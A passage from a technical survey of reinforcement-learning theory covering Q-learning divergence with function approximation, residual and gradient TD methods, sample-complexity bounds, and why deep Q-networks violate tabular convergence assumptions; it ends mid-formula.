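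A small change to the two-state example makes Q-learning diverge on data from a single trajectory. Each state now has two actions, "advance", which leads to state 2, and "reset", which leads to state 1. The feature for "advance" is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and the feature for "reset" is 0 in both. A behaviour policy that picks actions at random visits both states equally often. If w is positive, "advance" has the higher estimated value in both states, so the target is again 2γw, and w grows on average when γ exceeds 5/6. If the behaviour policy chose "advance" more than two-thirds of the time, w would shrink at γ = 0.9.

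If every "advance" earns a reward R, the projected Bellman equation can also have no solution or two solutions. At γ = 0.9, the average change in w is proportional to 3R + 0.4w when w is positive and to 3R − 5w when it is negative. For R = 1 this is always positive, so there is no solution and w increases forever. For R = −1 there are two solutions, w = −0.6 and w = 7.5. The greedy policy correctly chooses "reset" at w = −0.6, but at w = 7.5 it chooses "advance" and loses 1 at every step. Runs that start well above 7.5 tend to diverge, and runs that start well below it tend to reach −0.6.

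Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that their theorem does not cover policies that keep changing with the estimates, but does apply if the policy eventually settles. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) show in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* that the weights in Q-learning with linear features stay bounded under some exploration rules.

In their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Off-policy data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. For evaluating a fixed policy with linear features, removing any one element restores convergence. Without function approximation, the values are stored in a table and the max-norm theorems apply. With data from the policy itself, the 1997 theorem applies. Without bootstrapping, the targets are observed returns that do not depend on w, so the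 update is true gradient descent. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still treats the triad as the central challenge for the theory.

### Residual gradients

Baird's own remedy was to follow the true gradient. The Bellman error of a state is (TV_w)(s) − V_w(s), the average of δ over next states. Averaging its square over the sampled states gives an objective that depends only on w, and the method that descends it is the residual gradient. If the next state is certain, the update is

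w ← w + αδ(φ(s) − γφ(s′)).

In the original two-state example, the residual gradient method changes w by −½α((2γ − 1)² + 4(1 − γ)²)w on average, which shrinks w for every γ. The method is stochastic gradient descent, so the guarantees for non-convex objectives also apply. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the method converges to a local minimum even with nonlinear approximation and off-policy data, whereas most semi-gradient methods have no such guarantee.

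The gradient is hard to estimate when the next state is random, because the gradient of the squared average of δ is proportional to the average of δ times the average of its derivative. Estimating both averages from the same next state gives the gradient of the average of δ² instead, which also penalises the variance of the target. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state. A simulator can supply both, but an agent acting in the world usually gets only one.

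The bias can be large even with a table. In the three-entry example, the policy that always chooses "try" has true values of 16.4 for A and 20 for B. If the algorithm samples A and B equally often and uses one next state per update, it converges to 12.7 for A and 14.3 for B.

Two next states remove this bias, but the solution is still different when the features cannot represent the true values. Add a reward of 1 per step to the original two-state process, with γ = 0.9. Both true values are then 10, while the estimates must have the form w and 2w. The weight that each criterion selects depends on how many samples come from state 1:

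| Criterion | w, with 10% from state 1 | w, with 50% from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fit to the true values | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Projected Bellman equation | 6.8 | −7.5 |
| Smallest mean squared Bellman error | 1.0 | −0.9 |

With 10% of the samples from state 1, the residual gradient method estimates the values as 1 and 2, far below the true values. The semi-gradient method converges to 6.8 and 13.6, much closer to them. Raising w from the residual gradient solution would reduce the Bellman error in state 2 but increase it in state 1, and the w that balances these errors has little relation to the true values.

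Residual gradients can also be slow. If all updates came from state 2, the semi-gradient method would shrink w at a rate proportional to 1 − γ, and the residual gradient method at a rate proportional to (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, the residual gradient method would be ten times slower. Baird also proposed residual algorithms, which blend the two updates to gain speed while keeping stability.

### Gradient temporal-difference methods

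In 2009 Sutton, Hamid Maei and colleagues published methods that keep the semi-gradient solution but reach it by true gradient descent. Their objective is the squared distance between the two sides of the projected Bellman equation, ‖V_w − ΠTV_w‖_d². It equals g·C⁻¹g, where g is the average of δφ(s) and C is the average of the matrix φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. The gradient again contains a product of averages, but the algorithm can learn one of them separately. One version, GTD2, keeps a second weight vector u that estimates C⁻¹g and makes two updates per transition:

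u ← u + β(δ − φ(s)·u)φ(s),

w ← w + α(φ(s) − γφ(s′))(φ(s)·u).

Because u summarises many earlier transitions, each update needs only one next state. When the data come from another policy, a ratio of action probabilities corrects the updates. Sutton, Maei and colleagues proved almost-sure convergence for independent samples and linear features, using Borkar and Meyn's test to show that the iterates stay bounded.

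In the zero-reward two-state example with equal sampling and γ = 0.9, the semi-gradient method changes w by +0.2αw on average. Once u has settled, GTD2 changes it by −0.016αw, so it converges, but slowly. If 10% of the samples come from state 1, both methods converge, but GTD2 shrinks w about 13 times more slowly for the same α. GTD2 also has a second step size to tune.

Convergence does not guarantee accurate values either. In the table above, GTD2 with equal sampling would converge to w = −7.5 and assign values of −7.5 and −15 to states whose true value is 10. The 1997 error bound does not rule this out, because it applies only when the sampling matches the policy's long-run distribution.

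These theorems concern a fixed policy. The maximum in Q-learning makes the average target a nonlinear function of w, so the objective is generally no longer convex, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution.

### Averaging approximators

A different repair restricts the features so that the approximation step cannot increase the max norm. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of methods that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which estimates a value by averaging the stored values of the k most similar examples. Averaging cannot increase the max norm because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the largest absolute value among the numbers averaged. Applying H and then averaging therefore still contracts by the factor γ. The features 1 and 2 lack this property because the estimate for state 2 is twice the stored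 weight.

Gordon also showed that such an algorithm exactly solves a modified environment with added random jumps. For example, if the estimate at s′ is 0.7 times the value stored for x plus 0.3 times the value stored for y, it equals the average value of jumping from s′ to x with probability 0.7 and to y with probability 0.3.

The simplest case is state aggregation, which divides the states into groups and stores one value per group. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that it converges almost surely, whatever fixed distribution the algorithm uses to sample states within each group. If optimal values within a group differ by at most e, the limit is within e/(1 − γ) of the optimal values, and the greedy policy's value is within 2γe/(1 − γ)² of optimal. Both bounds are attainable.

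They applied the method to Tetris with two features, the height of the wall (0 to 20) and the number of holes (0 to 200), which gives 4,221 combinations. With their discount factor of 0.9999, the bound on the error in the values is 10,000 times the spread within a group, so convergence is little evidence that the program will play well. Each additional feature multiplies the number of groups.

*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, August 2026) extended averaging to infinitely many features. The method stores a continuous function θ on a space of latent points instead of a finite list of weights. One map reconstructs action values by averaging θ, and another compresses Bellman targets back into a function on the latent space. Neither map can increase the largest absolute value, so applying reconstruction, H and compression in sequence is a contraction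 with factor γ and has one fixed point.

The compression step weights state-action pairs by how often the behaviour policy visits them. Since the learner does not know these frequencies, Wang gives one algorithm that estimates them and another that does not need them. After n steps along a single trajectory, the largest error in θ is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This error depends on the number of noticeably different latent points rather than their total number. One application takes a trained neural network, freezes everything except its output weights and treats the neurons of the last hidden layer as the latent points. Thousands of neurons that respond almost identically then count as roughly one. The guarantee does not cover training the earlier layers. It bounds the distance to the method's own fixed point, which can still differ from Q⋆ by an amount that depends on how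 well the averages can represent Q⋆.

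## 2003 to 2021: how many samples Q-learning needs

The proofs of 1992 to 1994 show that a table of action values converges to Q⋆, but they don't bound how long this takes. Later work counted the observed transitions, or samples, that Q-learning needs before every entry of the table is within ε of Q⋆, either with high probability or on average. This count is called the sample complexity. Most papers assume rewards between 0 and 1, so optimal values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the range is 0 to 100, so ε = 1 allows an error of 1% of the range.

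### Why steps of 1/k are too small

A process with one state, one action and no reward is enough to show the problem. The true value is zero and there is no noise, so Q-learning with step size α turns an estimate x into x + α(γx − x). With α = 1/k at update k, this is

x ← (1 − (1 − γ)/k)x.

The logarithm of each multiplier is about −(1 − γ)/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k grows like log k, so the error shrinks like k^(−(1−γ)). Reducing the error by another factor of ten takes 10^(1/(1−γ)) times as many updates, which is 10¹⁰ times as many at γ = 0.9 and 10¹⁰⁰ times as many at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99 the recursion is the same as gradient descent on ½ · 0.01x² with steps of 1/k, which was just as slow.

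The slowness arises because steps of 1/k give the early targets, which contain wrong estimates, as much weight as recent ones.

Szepesvári had already found this slow rate in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997). When state-action pairs are drawn from a fixed distribution and γ is above ½, the error after t samples is at most of order t^(−R(1−γ)), where R is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. If R = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound shrinks only as t^(−0.01).

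Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, gave finite-sample bounds. With step sizes of 1/k, their bound on the number of updates is of order 2^(1/(1−γ))/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also gave a simple example where the number of updates does grow exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so a better proof could not remove that dependence.

### Larger steps

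Their remedy was to use steps of k^(−ω), with ω between ½ and 1, for which the number of updates grows only polynomially with the effective horizon. Another remedy keeps the 1/k shape but rescales it to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k). In the one-entry example, the multiplier at update k then becomes

(1 + (1 − γ)(k − 1)) / (1 + (1 − γ)k).

Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so after k updates the error is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) of its starting value. The table below gives the number of updates that reduce the error tenfold in this noiseless example:

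| Step size at update k | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 230 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) | 90 | 900 |
| k^(−3/4) | about 1,900 | about 12 million |
| 1/k | about 5 × 10⁹ | about 6 × 10⁹⁹ |

Rescaling the steps in this way requires only γ, which the user knows, whereas stochastic gradient descent would need the curvature.

Larger steps also leave more noise. Late in a run at γ = 0.99, the rescaled schedule gives about 63% of the weight in each entry to the most recent 1% of its targets. With steps of k^(−ω), the noise falls only like k^(−ω/2), compared with k^(−1/2) for rescaled steps. Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for steps of k^(−ω) has one term for the noise and one for the starting error:

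(1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω)).

Raising ω reduces the first term and increases the second. At ω = 4/5, both terms grow like the fifth power of the effective horizon, but the number of updates grows like 1/ε^2.5 instead of 1/ε².

### How noise accumulates over the horizon

Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, showed that rescaled steps achieve both the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) and the rate 1/ε². Tsitsiklis's proof allowed the noise to grow with the table. Wainwright's proof uses Ĥ, the Bellman operator with each average over next states replaced by one sampled next state. Because Ĥ is itself monotone and shrinks max-norm distances by the discount factor γ, only the noise at the solution, ĤQ⋆ − Q⋆, matters. This noise has the same distribution at every update and does not depend on the current table.

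Wainwright follows three quantities: a table n that averages this noise, a number b that starts at the initial error, and a number a that starts at zero. At each update,

n ← (1 − α)n + α(ĤQ⋆ − Q⋆),

b ← (1 − (1 − γ)α)b,

a ← (1 − (1 − γ)α)a + γα‖n‖∞.

The error of every entry lies between n − a − b and n + a + b, where b is what remains of the starting error and a is noise that the Bellman operator has passed from one entry to another.

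The power of the horizon follows from the sizes of these terms. Late in the run, α is about 1/((1 − γ)k). If σ is the largest standard deviation of a sampled target at Q⋆, the entries of n have size about σ√α, or σ/√((1 − γ)k). The number a settles near ‖n‖∞/(1 − γ), because each update removes only a fraction (1 − γ)α of it. The error is therefore of order σ/((1 − γ)^1.5 √k), which falls below ε after about

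σ²/((1 − γ)³ε²)

updates. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so σ² is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)², and the worst case is the fifth power.

Wainwright also tested the formula on a five-state process where σ² is only of order 1/(1 − γ), so the formula predicts a fourth power. The simulations used γ from 0.60 to 0.90, with 1,000 runs of a million steps for each algorithm and setting. Fitting the number of updates needed for an error of about 0.135 gave exponents of 4.03 for rescaled steps and 4.07 for steps of k^(−3/4). In another example, a state leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 forever or −1 forever. Here σ² does reach order 1/(1 − γ)², but the fifth power did not appear in practice. The bound is loose because the noise in that one state does not recur at later steps, but a grows as if it did. Wainwright knew of no process that required the fifth power.

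### The fourth power is exact

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled the question for synchronous updating. With |S| states and |A| actions, each update of the whole table uses |S||A| samples. They proved that, for at least two actions and ε up to 1, a total of order

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that Q-learning cannot do better in general. With only one action, Q-learning reduces to evaluating a fixed policy, and the third power is enough. No method can improve on the third power in the worst case, with one action or with several.

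This table lists the main bounds on the number of synchronous updates, without constants and logarithmic factors. Multiplying a bound by |S||A| gives the number of samples.

| Result | Step size at update k | Updates | γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour | 1/k | 2^(1/(1−γ))/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10³⁸ |
| Even-Dar and Mansour | k^(−4/5) | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε^2.5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Wainwright | 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
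| Li and colleagues, several actions | rescaled, or constant near (1 − γ)³ε² | 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues, one action | rescaled, or constant near (1 − γ)³ε² | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Lower bound for any method | any | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ |

For constant steps, a general proof that smooths the max norm had also reached the fifth power in 2020.

The improvement for one action comes from tracking the noise through the process instead of replacing it by its largest entry at every step. Errors from independent samples partly cancel as they spread from state to state, which saves one power of the horizon. The second saving comes from the variance of the total discounted reward. This total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)². The variance is the sum of contributions from all steps of a trajectory, so the next state cannot be highly uncertain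 at every step.

With several actions, the greedy policy changes along with the table. Li and colleagues bound the error from below by passing it along the optimal policy, which is fixed, and from above by passing it along whatever policy is greedy at each update. Both arguments end with an inequality in which the later error depends on the earlier error. If a stands for 1/((1 − γ)⁴T) times logarithmic factors, where T is the number of updates, the inequality is roughly

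error at time t ≤ √(a(1 + largest error since time t/2)).

For a = 0.01 and a starting error of 100, applying this inequality repeatedly gives bounds of 1.0, 0.14 and 0.11, so the large initial error soon has little effect on the bound.

### Overestimation

The lower bound comes from a process with four states. State 0 gives a reward of 0 forever, and state 3 gives a reward of 1 per step forever. States 1 and 2 also give a reward of 1 per step, but from either one the process moves to state 0 with probability (1 − γ)/(3γ) and otherwise stays in the same state. State 1 has two identical actions, and state 2 has one. At γ = 0.99, the probability of moving to state 0 is 1/297, states 1 and 2 have value 75, and state 3 has value 100.

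The two actions in state 1 have the same true value, but their estimates contain different noise, so the larger estimate is too high on average. This overestimate enters the next targets of both actions, and taking the maximum again adds to it.

We can calculate the size of the effect for a small constant step size α by treating the averaged noise as Gaussian. A sampled target in state 1 has a standard deviation of about 4.3. With α = 10⁻⁴, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.043, and the larger one exceeds their mean by 0.017 on average. Each target includes almost all of the previous overestimate, so the overestimate grows by a factor of 75, to about 1.3. In state 2, where there is no maximum, the estimate is right on average and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.26.

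Both errors are proportional to √α, but they depend differently on the horizon. In state 2, independent errors of both signs accumulate and partly cancel, whereas in state 1 the maximum adds a positive amount every time, so the errors don't cancel. This is why the number of samples has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, bringing the overestimate down to 0.26 requires a step size about 24 times smaller.

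Overestimation is this large only when actions are nearly tied. If the reward for the second action in state 1 were 0.2 lower, its estimate would almost never be the larger one at α = 10⁻⁴, and the overestimate would nearly disappear. This also explains why the offset here is proportional to √α, whereas Zhang and Xie found an offset proportional to α for processes in which every state has a single best action.

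Li and colleagues had to show that no choice of step size avoids the problem. Their theorem covers tables that start at zero, with either constant steps or steps of 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)k) for any c > 0. If the steps are too small, state 2 keeps too much of its starting error. For constant steps below 1/((1 − γ)T), its value at γ = 0.99 is still at least 10 too low on average after T updates. If the steps are too large, the estimate for state 2 fluctuates too much. With steps in between, Q-learning overestimates state 1 unless the low starting values cancel the excess. Even then the estimates are wrong, because a starting error large enough to cancel the excess in state 1 would leave the value of state 3 too low.

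The lower bound applies to the last table of a run, not to the average of all the tables, which is often used to reduce noise. For rescaled steps, *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) bounds the error of this average by a leading term that falls like 1/√T plus a remainder of order 1/((1 − γ)⁶T) times a constant that depends on the process. At γ = 0.99 the remainder is 10¹²/T times that constant, so the guarantee may be useful only for very long runs.

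### Methods that need fewer samples

A model-based method reaches the third power by drawing the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimating the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and solving the estimated process, for example by value iteration. This gives every sample equal weight, which Q-learning cannot do because its old targets contain outdated values.

In state 1 at γ = 0.99, a model-based method with 100,000 samples of each action has a typical error of about 1. It overestimates the value by about 0.6 on average, which is no larger than the ordinary noise. Q-learning with a constant step size needs α ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ to bring its overestimate down to 1, and then about 8 million updates to reduce the starting error of 75 to 0.1. That is about 80 times the model-based method's 100,000 samples per action, close to the factor of 100 between the third and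 fourth powers of 1/(1 − γ).

Storing a model can take more memory than Q-learning. Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair, while a table of estimated transition probabilities can need up to |S| numbers for each pair.

Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Wainwright proposed in a separate 2019 paper, reaches the third power without storing a model. It works in stages. At the start of each stage it freezes a reference table Q̄ and uses a large batch of samples to compute an accurate estimate H̃Q̄ of HQ̄. It then updates

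Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(ĤQ − ĤQ̄ + H̃Q̄),

using the same sampled next states in ĤQ and ĤQ̄. If Q is close to Q̄, the noise in the two terms almost cancels, so the steps can be large without leaving much noise. The remaining error comes mostly from the batch, whose samples all have equal weight. The batch for the next stage then uses the improved table.

Speedy Q-learning (2011) adds a momentum term and uses twice the computation and storage of ordinary Q-learning. Its sample bound grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), and the 2021 result shows that ordinary Q-learning already achieves the same order. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) is designed to reduce overestimation. It keeps two tables, choosing an action with one and evaluating it with the other. Its variants became popular with neural networks, where overestimation also occurs, but Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody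 had proved that the tabular version needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

### Learning from a single trajectory

With asynchronous updating, the number of samples also depends on the behaviour policy, and two quantities measure how good its data are. The first is μ, the long-run fraction of time that the trajectory spends on the rarest state-action pair, which is at most 1/(|S||A|). The second is the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps until the distribution of the current pair is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation distance, wherever the trajectory started.

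Step sizes of 1/t at time t converge even more slowly in the asynchronous case than in the synchronous case. Consider a state-action pair that always leads back to itself and takes up a fraction μ of the updates. Its error shrinks like t^(−μ(1−γ)). With μ = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.99, the exponent is −10⁻⁶, and a tenfold reduction takes about 10^1,000,000 steps.

Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, therefore use steps of h/(t + t₀), with h at least 4/(μ(1 − γ)). The factor 1/μ makes up for rare visits, much as a separate step size for each pair would. To handle the dependence between samples, they look back about t_mix · log₂(2/μ) steps. Whatever the situation then, each pair has a probability of at least μ/2 of being updated now, so every entry contracts at a guaranteed average rate. Their bound matches the fifth power of 1/(1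 − γ) known for synchronous updating, but it also has a factor of t_mix/μ².

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, removed one factor of μ and separated the mixing time from the accuracy. The first term in their bound is the number of samples needed if they were drawn independently from the long-run distribution. The second is the number needed, once, for the trajectory to approach that distribution, and it does not grow as ε shrinks. The 2021 paper then reduced the power in the first term from five to four.

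The table shows these bounds without constants and logarithms. The last column assumes γ = 0.99, ε = 1, μ = 10⁻⁴ for the rarest pair, and a mixing time of 1,000 steps.

| Result | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman | t_mix/(μ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10²¹ |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1 − γ)) | 10¹⁴ |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1 − γ)) | 10¹² |
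| Li and colleagues, 2020, variance-reduced | 1/(μ(1 − γ)³ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1 − γ)) | 10¹⁰ |

The mixing term is 10⁹ samples in the last three rows, so it matters only for the variance-reduced method. These figures are upper bounds for the worst process of a given size, and an easy process may need far fewer samples. All of the bounds contain 1/μ, so a behaviour policy that rarely visits one state-action pair weakens the guarantee for the whole Q-table.

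The single-trajectory bounds in the table assume that the behaviour policy stays fixed. In practice a learner usually shifts towards actions that look good, so the visiting frequencies depend on its current Q-values. In their 2025 paper on linear features, Liu and colleagues also derived a mean-square convergence rate for tabular Q-learning under such a changing policy, which favours actions with higher estimated values but always keeps some random exploration.

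The average operator, which blends HQ with Q in proportion to the visiting frequencies, then changes with the table. Two different tables have different frequencies, so the operator need not bring them closer. But Q⋆ is a fixed point of the blend for every set of frequencies, so applying the operator to any table multiplies its distance to Q⋆ by at most 1 − d(1 − γ), where d is the lowest frequency that the exploration guarantees for any state-action pair. Liu and colleagues call this property a pseudo-contraction and use it in their proof in place of the ordinary contraction.

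## 2013 to 2019: deep Q-networks and the assumptions they violate

Tabular sample bounds do not cover a learner that has to estimate the values of states it has never seen. After the divergence examples of the 1990s, most researchers who needed such estimates kept to linear features. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind returned to nonlinear networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained a neural network with a form of Q-learning to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. With the same settings for every game, the method beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. The values did not diverge in any experiment, although the method had no convergence guarantee. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended it to 49 games and scored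 more than 75% as well as a professional tester on 29 of them.

### The algorithm

A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated value for every action at once. The 2015 network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Its weights w number about 1.7 million. A target network Q̄ has the same structure but uses an older copy of the weights. Training repeats the following steps:

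1. With probability ε, choose a random action. Otherwise choose the action with the largest Q_w(s, a). Repeat the action for four frames.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which keeps the most recent million.
3. Draw a minibatch of 32 transitions at random from the buffer. For each, compute the target y = r + γ max_b Q̄(s′, b), or y = r if the game ended.
4. Take one gradient step on w to reduce the average of (y − Q_w(s, a))² over the minibatch.
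5. After every C updates, copy w into the target network.

The exploration rate ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. The discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm clips rewards to the range [−1, 1] so that the same learning rate works for all the games. The 2013 version had no step 5 and computed its targets from the current weights.

Experience replay uses each transition in several updates and mixes data from many past policies. Consecutive frames are strongly correlated, and random sampling from the replay buffer breaks up that correlation. Mnih and colleagues added the target network because an update that raises Q_w(s, a) often also raises the values at the next state, and therefore the target for Q_w(s, a).

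They tested both parts by training agents for 10 million frames with and without each one, at three learning rates, and reporting the highest average score from evaluations every 250,000 frames. Course slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce these scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
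| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |

In these games, replay matters more than the target network. Replay alone reaches 76% of the full algorithm's score in Breakout and 55% in River Raid, while the target network alone reaches 3% and 39%. The comparison somewhat favours the full algorithm, because Mnih and colleagues had chosen the other settings in an informal search on five games, including Breakout. A low score also does not show that the values diverged, since the comparison measures only scores.

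### Regression inside, value iteration outside

While Q̄ is frozen, the target y does not depend on w, so the gradient of the loss is the average of −2(y − Q_w(s, a)) times the gradient of Q_w(s, a). The update has the same form as the semi-gradient update in the linear case, but here it follows the full gradient. Between copies, the algorithm therefore performs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the regression problem of predicting y from (s, a).

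For a given pair, the average of y over next states is (HQ̄)(s, a). The expected loss splits into two parts:

E[((HQ̄)(s, a) − Q_w(s, a))²] + E[variance of y given (s, a)].

The variance does not depend on w, so minimising the loss brings Q_w as close as possible to HQ̄ in squared error, weighted by how often each pair appears in the buffer. One next state is enough here, whereas the residual gradient method needed two independent next states because its variance term depended on w.

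If the network could represent HQ̄ and the regression ran to completion, each copy would replace Q̄ by HQ̄, which is value iteration. In practice, each round gives HQ̄ + e for some table of errors e. If no entry of e exceeds ε in absolute value, each round changes the largest distance Δ from Q⋆ to at most γΔ + ε, so Δ settles at or below ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 per round can accumulate to 10. But regression does not control the largest entry of e. A network that fits 999,999 of a million stored transitions exactly and is wrong by 10 on the other has a root-mean-square error of 0.01.

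Training also stops each regression long before it finishes. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, updated the network every 4 agent steps and the target network every 2,500. Each round therefore had 625 updates and 20,000 draws, equal to 2% of a full buffer's size. Longer rounds would give a better fit but spread new information more slowly. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a tenfold longer target-update interval lowered DQN's average score by 22.6%.

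The original two-state example, where the estimates are w and 2w and all rewards are zero, still diverges when the target is frozen. With equal sampling and γ = 0.9, fitting w fully to each frozen target multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows tenfold after the weights have been copied to the target network about 30 times. With 1,000 updates between copies, that takes about 30,000 updates, compared with about 130 without a target network.

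### The tabular assumptions, one by one

The theorems of 1992 to 1994 guarantee convergence to Q⋆ under conditions that a deep Q-network does not meet equally well; it comes much closer to meeting some than others. The table also lists a fixed sampling distribution, which later results for tabular methods and linear features assume.

| Assumption | Status in a deep Q-network |
|---|---|
| One independent entry per state-action pair | False |
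| Infinitely many updates of every pair | Possible in an endless run, never in a real one |
| Decreasing step sizes | False, by choice |
| Noise with zero mean given the past | False with replay |
| Fixed sampling distribution | False, but the 1994 theorem does not need it |
| Contraction in the max norm | Unverified for real games, false in small examples |

**Independent entries.** The network's input has 28,224 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so there are about 10^68,000 possible inputs. The same 1.7 million weights determine the values of all of them, and changing one weight generally changes many values. The input also does not fully describe the game. Mnih and colleagues define the state as the whole history of screens and actions, but the network receives only the last four frames, so histories that end in the same four frames must share their values.

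**Infinitely many updates.** With finitely many states and episodes that always end, ε-greedy exploration would eventually visit every reachable pair infinitely often. But with 18 actions and ε = 0.1, the agent reaches a state that requires 20 particular exploratory actions in a row only about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. The 2015 agents trained for about 12.5 million actions per game. The condition can therefore hold in the limit even if an actual run never reaches some of those pairs.

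Deep Q-networks violate the assumption that step sizes decrease. Mnih and colleagues used RMSProp, and van Hasselt and colleagues used Adam with a fixed step size of 0.0001. Both methods also divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the update is not a plain stochastic approximation step. A fixed step size is easy to replace with a decreasing one, and it is probably the least harmful violation, since for a contraction with well-behaved noise it only keeps the error from shrinking below some level.

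**Zero-mean noise.** *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) writes the regression as y = (HQ̄)(s, a) + noise, where the noise has mean zero given (s, a). This assumption holds for a fresh transition and a frozen Q̄ that has not learned from it. It fails for a replayed transition, because the next state is already known. Suppose the buffer contains a single "try" from the three-entry example, and it led to B. With Q̄ at the optimal values, every replay gives the target 18, so the estimate approaches 18 instead of 16.36. Storing more outcomes would reduce the error, but replaying the same one does not. With the settings of van Hasselt and colleagues, the algorithm draws each transition about eight times on average before discarding it.

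Minibatches are not independent samples either. Halgryn and colleagues found that trajectories and buffer data clearly violate independence in several standard simulated tasks, although the correlations within minibatches decay roughly exponentially.

Error clipping adds another bias. The 2015 algorithm limits y − Q_w(s, a) to between −1 and 1 in each update, which made training more stable. If y is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but the clipped updates average to zero where 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × Q. The estimate therefore settles at Q ≈ 0.11, about a ninth of the correct value.

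Deep Q-networks don't sample from a fixed distribution, because the policy changes with every update and the contents of the replay buffer change with it. Tsitsiklis's theorem allows a changing distribution, but the theorem on linear temporal-difference learning and most single-trajectory sample bounds do not. The change within one round is small, because 2,500 new transitions replace only 0.25% of a full buffer.

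Whether the average update contracts depends on how the network generalises.

### How an update reaches other states

In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) studied the update without a target network. Let x and y now stand for state-action pairs, and let the neural tangent kernel K(x, y) be the inner product of the gradients of Q_w(x) and Q_w(y) with respect to the weights. A small update from pair y with error δ and step size α changes Q_w(x) by about αδK(x, y). In a table, K(x, y) is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, and with linear features it is φ(x)·φ(y).

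This is enough to show how an error spreads. Suppose the agent updates a pair y whose estimate is 1 below its target, and let y′ be the best-looking pair in the next state. When the estimate for y rises by a small amount, the estimate for y′ rises by g = K(y′, y)/K(y, y) times as much, and the target by γg times as much. The gap closes only when the estimate has risen by

1/(1 − γg).

In a table where y′ differs from y, g is 0 and the estimate rises by 1. Successive frames of a game look almost alike, so g could plausibly be close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the estimate rises by 100 when g = 1, and the gap never closes when g is above 1.01. A target network leads to the same limit when g = 1, but it spreads the rise over hundreds of rounds, with the estimate rising by 1 in the first round, 0.99 in the next and so on. This gives updates from y′ itself time to correct the error.

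If the agent has not tried action y′ in a state, the value of that state-action pair changes only through generalisation from other pairs. The maximum selects y′ when an overestimate makes its value the largest. Achiam and colleagues describe a loop in which generalisation raises the values of pairs missing from the data, bootstrapping passes the excess to pairs in the data, and generalisation then raises the missing pairs again.

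Averaged over the buffer, the update to the whole table of values is approximately

Q ← Q + αKD(HQ − Q),

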